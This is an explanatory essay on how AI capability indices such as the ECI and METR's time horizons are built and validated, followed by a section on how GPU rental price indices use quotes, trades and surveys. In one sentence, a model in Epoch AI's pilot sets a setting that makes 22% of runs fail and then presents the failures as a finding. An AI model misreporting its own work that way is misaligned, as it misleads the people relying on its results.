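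The percentages have limited reliability. Pairs of experts separately coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was .524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer for about 76% of papers. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so we can't tell from it how many of the ECI's 41 components have these weaknesses. A benchmark can also be valid even if its makers never argued that it was.

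Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the ability precisely, say what it excludes and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that ability. A reasoning test with a strict output format also tests formatting.
3. Choose representative questions. Exams that forbid calculators use convenient numbers, so they do not predict how a model will cope with awkward ones.
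4. Explain the limitations of any reused data, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Check whether models could have seen the questions in training, and keep some questions private.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail for lack of the ability or for some other reason.
8. Justify the claim to validity at each step, from the definition to the task to the score.

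They try the list on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the worked example above, and judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics. They want more argument before anyone treats it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension. The same scores thus support a narrow claim better than a broad one, and the claim that an index measures general capability is very broad.

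Jo and Wilson add that a scoring formula assumes a theory of what capability is. For example, two questions might have the same difficulty, set at 0, but slopes of 2 and 1 in the logistic formula. If one model answers only the steeper question correctly and another answers only the flatter one correctly, both have an accuracy of 50%, but the best-fitting capability is 0.42 for the first model and −0.42 for the second. Other theories don't reduce capability to a single number. One treats it as a list of skills that a model has or lacks. Under this theory, working out 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction, and skill at addition can't make up for being unable to subtract.

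### Why capability has no natural unit

Even if everyone agreed on what "general capability" means, an index could put models in the right order but get the distances between them wrong. An ordinal scale gives only the order. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in score also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, adds a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that existing measures of AI capability are only ordinal, although people routinely read them as interval scales.

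Percent correct is the simplest case. A gain from 40% to 50% removes a sixth of a model's errors, and a gain from 85% to 95% removes two-thirds. Which gain is the bigger improvement depends on the job. An autopilot is useless until it is almost always right, while a system that produced a scientific breakthrough on a few percent of its attempts would be transformative.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, have a better claim to equal intervals. Some AI leaderboards use similar ratings to summarize which of two models' answers people prefer. If players A and B have ratings S_A and S_B, then:

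P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

Ten extra Elo points multiply a player's odds of winning by 10^(10/400), or about 1.06, at any rating level. But the odds of winning depend on the contest as well as on skill. The better player wins more reliably in tennis than the better team does in football, so the same difference in skill can produce a larger rating gap in tennis. Similarly, a model with 1,000 to 1 odds of beating another in coding contests is not necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

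The essay objects to Epoch AI treating the ECI as linear, because the logistic curve creates the intervals. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the curve counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. A different curve would give different distances, and Ho and colleagues found that a clipped straight line predicts scores just as well. The essay concedes that changing the curve would alter small gaps much more than the overall picture.

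This view puts more weight on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once stretched and shifted. Without that assumption, the method cannot distinguish a change in the models' rate of progress from a change in the benchmarks. If progress slowed while new benchmarks became sensitive to ever smaller differences, scores could keep rising at the old rate. Statistical methods that drop the assumption recover only the order of the models.

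An hour is the same length everywhere, but measuring capability in time still requires choosing a scale, and that choice rests on a judgment about what counts as equal progress. METR's time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, the 426-minute step between these two versions would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The essay considers this absurd and suggests using the logarithm, because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. On that scale, the step is about 1.3 doublings.

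### When two scales disagree about acceleration

Here is an invented example with four models released six months apart. The second scale is the logistic conversion used earlier, ln[p / (1 − p)], with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Percent correct | Gain | Converted score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | – | 0.000 | – |
| B | 70 | 20 | 0.847 | 0.85 |
| C | 85 | 15 | 1.735 | 0.89 |
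| D | 95 | 10 | 2.944 | 1.21 |

Progress is slowing in percent correct and speeding up on the converted scale. Both scales use the same answers and put the models in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. Their levels correlate at 0.97, which most people would call excellent agreement, but their changes correlate at −0.91.

The reason is general. Let x be the score on one scale at a given time and y = g(x) the score on another, where g always increases. Using primes for rates of change:

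y″ = g″(x) × (x′)² + g′(x) × x″

The last term has the same sign as x″, but the other depends on how g curves. In the example, x″ is negative because the percentage gains shrink, yet y″ is positive above 50% because g curves upward strongly enough there.

This problem doesn't affect many uses of an index. Someone choosing the best model needs only the models' ranking, and the essay accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model. A forecast of when a model will pass a given score doesn't need equal intervals either, since relabeling the scale changes the threshold and the model's score together and leaves the date the same.

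Extrapolating a trend depends on the scale, but forecasters can choose the scale that predicts best. In the example, adding another ten points to model D's score gives an impossible 105%, while adding another 1.21 on the converted scale gives a plausible 98.5%. If such forecasts keep coming true, the scale is useful even if its units don't represent equal amounts of capability.

Claims about speed also require a point to mean the same thing throughout the scale. Without that, the size of the change isn't meaningful when Epoch AI reports that the best score began rising 14 points a year instead of 6, or when Anthropic compares the slopes of two lines. A break in a previously steady trend is still informative, but it could come from the models or from the scale.

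### A distortion that two indices might share

The essay applies this to the acceleration that both the ECI and METR's time horizons show in 2024, suggesting that a shared quirk of measurement could have produced it. Ho and colleagues treated the close match between their scale and time horizons as support for the scale.

In the ECI, the acceleration coincides with the first reasoning models, but also with a burst of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes that average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks. If the new tests target what the new models are best at, the index may have shifted toward measuring those strengths.

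METR's task set has a similar division. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer tasks. The trend steepens around the point where models finish the short actions and start succeeding at the longer tasks. A long task is like a chain of short ones, so small differences in the success rate per step compound. Raising that rate from 95% to 98% lifts the chance of completing 20 steps in a row from 36% to 67%. A steady improvement in models could therefore look like an acceleration on both indices.

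The essay rightly calls its evidence far from conclusive. Slopes would also be steeper if capability really had accelerated and the newer benchmarks were simply sharper, in which case the ECI's formula would correct for them. Refitting the index separately on older and newer benchmarks might help settle the question, though the essay says that so little data would probably blur any trend. Until someone settles it, the agreement between the two indices is weaker evidence of an acceleration than two independent measurements would be.

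### One model, several scores

A definition of capability also has to specify which performance counts. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in its series of abstract puzzle benchmarks. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets it carry forward notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a Provider Adapter, and OpenAI's announcement highlighted that number, according to EconoTimes (2026). Anyone who includes this benchmark in an index has to choose between the two scores.

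Scores can differ just as much in meaning when the setup stays the same. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide how often it fails at things it can do. They therefore compare success on a single try with consistency, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 times out of 16.

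Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 85.8% on consistency, the share of question families they passed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed only 18.6% of families. Passing a family takes 16 correct answers, so if Astra's mistakes had been randomly distributed, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its mistakes cluster in a few families.

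The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries. According to Faisal, human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models' scores.

A capability index like the ECI measures single-try success, because it uses a model's average score on each benchmark. A model with a 90% chance of answering any question correctly has the same expected average as one that always gets the same 90% of questions right and always fails the rest, so the index doesn't distinguish between them. But the first model gets a question right four times in a row only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), while the second does so on 90% of questions. The second is much safer for a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised on work it has already tested.

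Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the ECI, but Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the exam's families, almost 19 percentage points fewer than Astra. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image and that mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of all wrong answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from how well the two models interpret images, rather than from how consistent they are.

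## The view that an index should be judged by what it predicts

Many people who use capability indices don't need to define capability themselves. A law firm choosing a model wants a number that predicts how good the model's contracts will be, whatever that number is called. On this view, an index is valid for a use if higher scores go with better results in that use, and the evidence has to come from outside the tests. The employer in Cronbach and Meehl's example took the same view of the block test.

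Epoch AI has some sympathy for this view. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that an acceleration in the ECI would be easier to interpret if the index tracked something with a direct effect on the world, and suggests that a point at the frontier might translate into revenue. METR instead built an outside unit into its index from the start.

### METR's time horizon

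METR measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

METR first pays people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates from experts or times from quality checks. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and checks for runs that earned credit by exploiting the scoring. Finally, it fits a logistic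 curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task:

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Turning the formula around gives the task length for any success rate p, in the form that METR (2026) uses:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4. A model with an h of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, and 45 minutes if β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much work an employer could safely hand over to them.

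This curve has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of h as the model's capability and the logarithm of t as the task's difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people on the task, while Epoch AI infers it from AI models' scores. METR also fits each model separately, so adding a new model does not change the results of older ones.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

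### Estimates and their uncertainty

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports 50% horizons that rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

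METR calculates its intervals by resampling. It repeatedly draws families of related tasks at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and calculates the horizon each time. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because few tasks were hard enough to stop the model, which leaves little data to show where its success rate falls to half. METR's David Rein, quoted by Lee, called the measurement "extremely noisy."

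The trend is steadier than any single estimate, but it also depends on the tasks. METR (2026) compared its original task set with a larger one that it adopted in January. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with either set. For models released since 2023, it was 165 days (interval 129 to 211) with the old set and 131 days with the new one. At a doubling time of 131 days, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 16 months of progress.

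*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If a model has an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task, it has a 35% chance on a one-hour task that is two units harder on the logistic scale and a 97% chance on one that is two units easier. Its average over the three tasks is 71%, because the hard task lowers the average by more than the easy one raises it. The task length at which the model really succeeds 80% of the time is therefore shorter than an hour. Correcting for this lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope much, and the paper's doubling time of 4.3 months is close to METR's.

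In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

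### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

METR itself warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of someone's job. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. Its contractors also start without background knowledge, so they take about as long as a new hire would, and longer than someone who already knows the project. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

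In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's list of differences to argue that the index provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no cooperation or competition with other agents, they seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. These points weaken any literal reading of the hours, but they leave open whether models with longer horizons are more useful at work.

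OpenAI has published data that bear on both matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are much lower than METR's curve suggests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at 4 hours. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that implies a β of 1, and the formula predicts success on 84% of three-hour tasks and 73% of six-hour tasks. The comparison is rough because it sets an Anthropic model on METR's tasks beside OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's tasks.

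Naam makes a similar comparison for newer models. He uses their ECI scores to extrapolate METR's trend, with the rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. He finds that on real work, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The gap could come from METR's index or from the extrapolation, which assumes that an old relationship between ECI and time horizon still holds.

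Part of the discrepancy probably arises because OpenAI and METR measure task length in the hours of people with different expertise. Naam notes that an expert in a field may need as little as a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take. If three hours for an OpenAI researcher equal 30 hours on METR's scale, the curve for Mythos Preview predicts 35% success, which is lower than the 46% that OpenAI reported. A tenfold conversion would therefore remove the gap at this length, though it would not fully close the gaps Naam found at 80% success. The conversion factor is only an estimate, and the size of the discrepancy depends heavily on it.

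METR's trend predicts the rate of change in the agents' time horizon better than it predicts the level. In October, OpenAI's agents had a 35% success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks, compared with 23% on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could do at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, as the trend would predict. But Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success between June and October. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models, so no single horizon describes the agents well.

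### Comparing scores with acceptable work

METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark mentioned earlier. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. They also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR adjusted for this. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor could revise a change after feedback, so the study is stronger evidence that test scores overstate how much of the agents' work is acceptable than of a limit on what agents can do.

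In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tried to bring the test itself closer to paid work, using tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as producing a legal brief. The best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality, and scores were rising roughly linearly over time. More task context and more reasoning effort also raised scores, so a GDPval result depends on the setup as well as the model.

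A test of this kind still requires choosing whose work to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that picking domains by their share of the economy is a mistake, because AI's effects are concentrated in a few domains. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and quantitative trading. An investor in AI companies might prefer that selection, while a labor ministry would have reason to prefer GDPval's.

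GDPval is also expensive, so it matters whether a cheaper test could predict its results. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) wrote benchmarks for 43 of the 44 occupations. They had GPT-5-mini play a worker and generate requests, 50 per occupation, and a second check removed any that were unrealistic or impossible to answer. Ten models responded, and an AI judge compared each response with one from OpenAI's o3-mini. The questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval.

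Within an occupation, model rankings on the new benchmark had an average correlation of 0.67 with rankings on GDPval. Wan and colleagues then tested whether general benchmarks predicted the GDPval rankings as well, a sensible check because nearly all benchmarks correlate with one another. The occupational benchmarks matched or beat the general ones in most comparisons, but only seven of nine results were statistically significant.

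That is moderate support for matching the test to the job. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 across ten models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.91. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it seems to, because the same ten models appear in all of them. GDPval is also a test itself, though one closer to real work. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a much larger set of models to predict economic benchmarks from other benchmarks, but it also leaves economic impact outside its scope.

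Standard rankings did worse in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025). On office tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases, newer models such as Llama 4 and Qwen 3 did not always beat their predecessors, although their benchmark scores implied they would. Roig's employer built the benchmark, and almost all of the 35 configurations tested were open models. Models so similar in ability are hard to rank with any index, so the result is little evidence about comparisons between a leading model and a weak one.

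In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work against the standards for human employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest in October, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer and presented the failures as a finding about the models.

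The average understates progress by leaving out a basic charting task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that work. If charting had counted as a sixth category with full marks, the leaders' average would have been about 71%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested another six models in November, including the two at the top of the ECI. None met the standard for employees. This is a good reason not to read a record ECI score as readiness to replace staff, but it is weaker evidence about the ECI itself, which does not specify a score at which a model becomes employable.

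The gap can be far larger on paid projects. In the Remote Labor Index, as Epoch AI describes it, AI agents do real jobs from freelancing platforms, and people grade their work against a freelancer's. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article cites early results in which the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of 240 projects. GPT-5 was among the agents tested, at 1.7%, so these results are too old to describe current models.

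### Why people dispute the outside measures

The results of using AI in real work can be as hard to interpret as test scores. In a 2025 METR trial, for example, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

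Random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers and those tools, but 16 people are a small sample, and one generation of tools cannot show whether better-scoring models help more. A follow-up that began later that year could have shown this, but many developers had come to rely on AI and held back tasks they did not want to do without it, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helps most. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true gain was probably larger because of the missing tasks.

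The same adaptation affects OpenAI's success rates. As the agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer tasks, so the success rate could stay flat while the agents became more useful. OpenAI's median researcher used 62% more agent time by value in October than in September, which suggests that researchers' habits were changing quickly.

Measuring in money still requires judgment. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each one-percent speedup, and put six models' horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human cost comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and METR calls it very uncertain.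 If people needed twice as much money per improvement, the same AI models would look considerably better.

Results depend partly on the graders' own standards. Epoch AI's employees assessed whether AI could do their jobs, and a different organization might accept a cluttered chart that Epoch AI would send back. Wan and colleagues used an AI judge instead of human graders, but an AI judge may give high scores to a style of answer that a client would not pay for.

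Adoption reflects what models can do even more slowly. Wan and colleagues estimated how much time AI could save on thousands of work tasks, and found that 79% of those with substantial estimated savings had little or no recorded use of Claude. Privacy rules and closed company systems were among the main obstacles. In an essay on why even ten-minute tasks resist automation, Epoch AI notes that a model cannot answer an email about a job offer without knowing whether the recipient wants the job. Low usage might mean that a model lacks an ability, or only that nobody has given it the information it needs. Revenue has the same weakness as a reference for the ECI, because it depends on prices and sales as well as capability.

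### What would count against an index

On this view, an index fails if its scores do not help predict results in its proposed use. Testing this properly requires naming the outcome in advance and comparing many models of about the same age, because newer models tend to have both higher scores and better results. If models with higher ECI scores were no better at a given kind of work than lower-scoring models released in the same months, the ECI would lack predictive validity for that work, even if it agreed closely with other benchmarks.

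The existing evidence does not show such a failure. In October, GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's work tasks and had the highest ECI score. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a higher ECI score. It also scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's internal follow-up to GDPval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Both results are consistent with the ECI's ranking, but the models' release dates would have predicted the second just as well. If an occupational test consistently predicted results better than the ECI, an employer would have a reason to stop using the ECI for hiring decisions about AI, even if the ECI remained useful for following the field.

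Time horizons are easier to refute because they are measured in hours. A manager who assigns three-hour tasks to a model because it has a 16-hour horizon needs the level to be right, and OpenAI's results suggest that it is too high for that purpose. A forecaster needs only the growth rate to carry over to delegated work. It would fail to do so if the horizon kept doubling while the tasks people could delegate stopped getting longer. Naam's figures for 80% success point in that direction, but they cover four months at one company.

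## What GPU rental price indices measure: quotes, surveys or trades

A GPU rental price should be easier to measure than a model's capability, because it has a natural unit, dollars per hour, and every sale is invoiced. But most of those invoices are private, and "an hour of an H100" can mean many different products. Index publishers therefore use whatever evidence they can get: advertised prices, records of completed trades, or surveys of buyers and sellers. These sources cover different parts of the market, so two indices can disagree even when both are accurate.

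### Why an hour of an H100 has no single price

The GPU rental market behaves differently depending on contract length. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, describes three segments. Short-term customers rent on demand, by the hour with no commitment, or sign up for less than three months. Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. In four- and five-year deals, AI labs reserve clusters that draw 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Most rentals are for at least six months, at prices the two sides negotiate privately.

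Prices also depend on the provider, which may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon), a neocloud (a smaller firm that specializes in renting out GPUs) or a marketplace such as Vast.ai, which lists machines from many owners. A lab training a large model needs thousands of GPUs with fast links between them, so a single GPU on a marketplace is a poor substitute for one in such a cluster. Labs that sign long deals often influence the cluster's storage and networking too, so their hourly rate covers more than the chip.

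Even identical machines can be worth different amounts. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats reserved capacity as a claim on something that can't be stored, becomes outdated as new chips arrive, and may not be delivered if the seller fails first. A customer who pays in advance would reasonably want a discount from a provider that is more likely to fail.

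Buyers have had little chance to compare terms. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute Just Like Oil* (2025) called the market "almost entirely bespoke", with each client describing its needs and the vendor naming a price. In CME Group's August announcement, Carmen Li, the chief executive of Silicon Data, said that two companies could pay very different prices for the same capacity and never learn which had the better deal.

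### How far the published figures differ

The figures below are in dollars per GPU-hour and date from spring 2026. *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), from the small index publisher CCIR, gives separate rates for three tiers of operator. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index and shows it beside surveyed prices for one-year contracts. The last figure is for a derivative based on the index of Ornn, a compute-pricing company, and is reported secondhand in LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.

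| Series | Date | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCIR, tier 1 | May 5 | 6.88 | 11.30 |
| CCIR, tier 2 | May 5 | 3.29 | 6.04 |
| CCIR, tier 3 | May 5 | 2.57 | 5.98 |
| SemiAnalysis, hourly composite | March (H100), April (B200) | 2.80 | 3.68 |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | March | 2.00–2.70 | – |
| Ornn-based derivative | May 25 | 2.94 | – |

Rents were rising and the dates differ by up to two months, which accounts for some of the spread. It doesn't explain the gap between CCIR's tiers, where the top H100 rate was 2.7 times the bottom one on the same day. Individual deals vary even more. Early in the year, customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour, 3.8 times SemiAnalysis's composite for April, for B200 spot capacity, which is spare machines that a provider can usually take back at short notice.

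### Indices built from advertised prices

The simplest design is a median of posted prices. GPU Markets, a small publisher, collects the rates that rental sites advertise in their public data feeds at 00:30 UTC each day and publishes the median. It says the index excludes negotiated contracts and private agreements.

CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) sets out a fuller version of the same idea. The document, dated July 28, is a draft that the company's oversight body had not approved. Its target quantity is the on-demand market price of one H100 in the SXM version, which plugs into a server board with fast links to other GPUs. The calculation runs every hour:

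1. Collect posted prices from 15 approved providers, none of them hyperscalers. If a feed fails, keep using its last price for up to 24 hours.
2. Convert each price to a single GPU, so that an eight-GPU machine at $20 an hour counts as $2.50. Remove duplicates, and accept marketplace listings only from machines that the marketplace has verified.
3. Average each provider's quotes. Drop any provider whose average has moved by more than 33% since its last accepted value, then any provider more than 60% away from the median of those remaining.
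4. Take the mean of all the remaining quotes, with a limit of 25% on any one provider's weight.
5. If fewer than five providers remain, publish the previous value again.

These rules are clear enough for outsiders to find weaknesses in them. The second step treats a GPU in an eight-GPU machine as equivalent to one rented alone, although some customers need the links between the GPUs. The fourth step gives every listing the same weight, whether or not anyone rents the machine.

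The limit on each provider's weight can also fail. If a provider's share of the quotes exceeds the limit, CF Benchmarks reduces the weight of each of its quotes equally until its share matches the limit. It then divides the excess among the other providers in proportion to their number of quotes, but doesn't check the limit again. Suppose the limit is 25% and five providers have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 quotes. The first provider's weight drops from 60% to 25%, which leaves 35 percentage points for the other four. The second has half of the remaining quotes, so it receives half of those points and rises from 20% to 37.5%, which is above the limit.

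The filter for sudden moves is meant to catch typing errors and faulty feeds, but it can also remove real price changes. If a provider raises its rate from $2.00 to $3.00 while the median is $2.20, the index drops that provider until its price is within 30% of the median. If the provider stays at $3.00, the median must reach about $2.31 before it can return. SemiAnalysis observes that on-demand prices typically stay flat for a long time and then jump, so the filter could easily treat a real increase as an error.

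CF Benchmarks gets prices for 13 of the panel's 15 providers through one platform, Shadeform, so the panel is less diverse than its size suggests. If that feed were down for more than a day, only two providers would be left and the index would repeat its last value.

Silicon Data's indices matter more commercially because CME plans to base futures on them. For the launch of its H100 index, Silicon Data (2025) drew on 3.5 million prices from various rental platforms and adjusted them to a standard configuration. A third-party guide, *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, describes the input as tens of thousands of listings from clouds, brokers and marketplaces, with outliers and short-lived distortions removed. Silicon Data publishes separate series for hyperscalers and neoclouds. Both CME contracts use the neocloud series for on-demand rental, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the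 AI economy*.

According to the guide, the index is meant to reflect the "marginal clearing price" rather than a simple average. In economics, the marginal clearing price is the price at which the last available unit sells. A listing shows only a provider's asking price, so estimating the clearing price from listings requires assumptions about which ones actually rent. Anyone checking the index needs to know those assumptions as well as the listings.

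Advertised prices are timely, and other people can check them. CF Benchmarks can publish every hour of the year, and anyone with access to the same feeds could repeat the calculation. A posted price is also a real offer to a small customer if the machine is available. In February and March 2026, machines often weren't available, and SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as "sold out" in its price table. When a provider is sold out, its posted price is a poor guide to what the next customer will have to pay.

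### An index built from trades

Ornn's Compute Price Index is meant to use only completed deals. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange, announced in May that it would base futures on the index. ICE (2026) calls it the first compute index "built only from printed transactions", meaning recorded trades. The index's stated target is the live spot price of GPU compute, with separate series for the H100, H200, B200 and other chips.

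The newsletter Innermost Loop, whose author helped set up Ornn, compares GPU time to electricity because an unused hour is lost. Ornn's index weights prices by region. Futures on it settle against an average over the whole contract period that gives larger trades more weight, so a one-day spike has a limited effect. In their announcement, ICE and Ornn did not name the trading venues or explain how Ornn filters unusual trades. Outsiders need both to judge whether the trades are representative.

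The argument for using trades is that a completed rental shows what a customer was willing to pay, whereas a provider can ask any price it likes. Weighting by volume also keeps expensive listings that nobody rents from affecting the index. But a trade index covers only the trades its publisher can see. Ornn's index tracks spot transactions, so it leaves out the long private contracts that make up most of the market.

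### The same invented day, measured two ways

Suppose five providers rent out H100s on the same day. One of them, Provider E, advertises a high on-demand rate but does nearly all its business with one large customer under a private contract.

| Provider | Posted price (dollars) | GPU-hours rented | Price paid (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 0 (sold out) | – |
| B | 2.40 | 1,000 | 2.40 |
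| C | 2.60 | 3,000 | 2.50 |
| D | 3.00 | 2,000 | 2.70 |
| E | 4.00 | 14,000 | 2.10 |

The median of the five posted prices is $2.60. For the volume-weighted mean, one multiplies each price paid by the hours rented, adds up the results and divides by the total hours:

(2.40 × 1,000 + 2.50 × 3,000 + 2.70 × 2,000 + 2.10 × 14,000) / 20,000 = 44,700 / 20,000 = $2.235

An index publisher would probably not see E's private contract. Without it, the trade index would be 15,300 / 6,000, or $2.55. The quote index and the trade index would be only five cents apart, and both would be more than 30 cents above the true average price per hour.

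An index based on every trade can move when the mix of trades changes, even if no provider changes a price. If E's customer rents nothing the next day and all else stays the same, the full volume-weighted mean rises 14%, from $2.235 to $2.55. A publisher can reduce this effect by keeping long contracts in a separate series, but then needs enough trades of each kind.

### Surveys and SemiAnalysis's two indices

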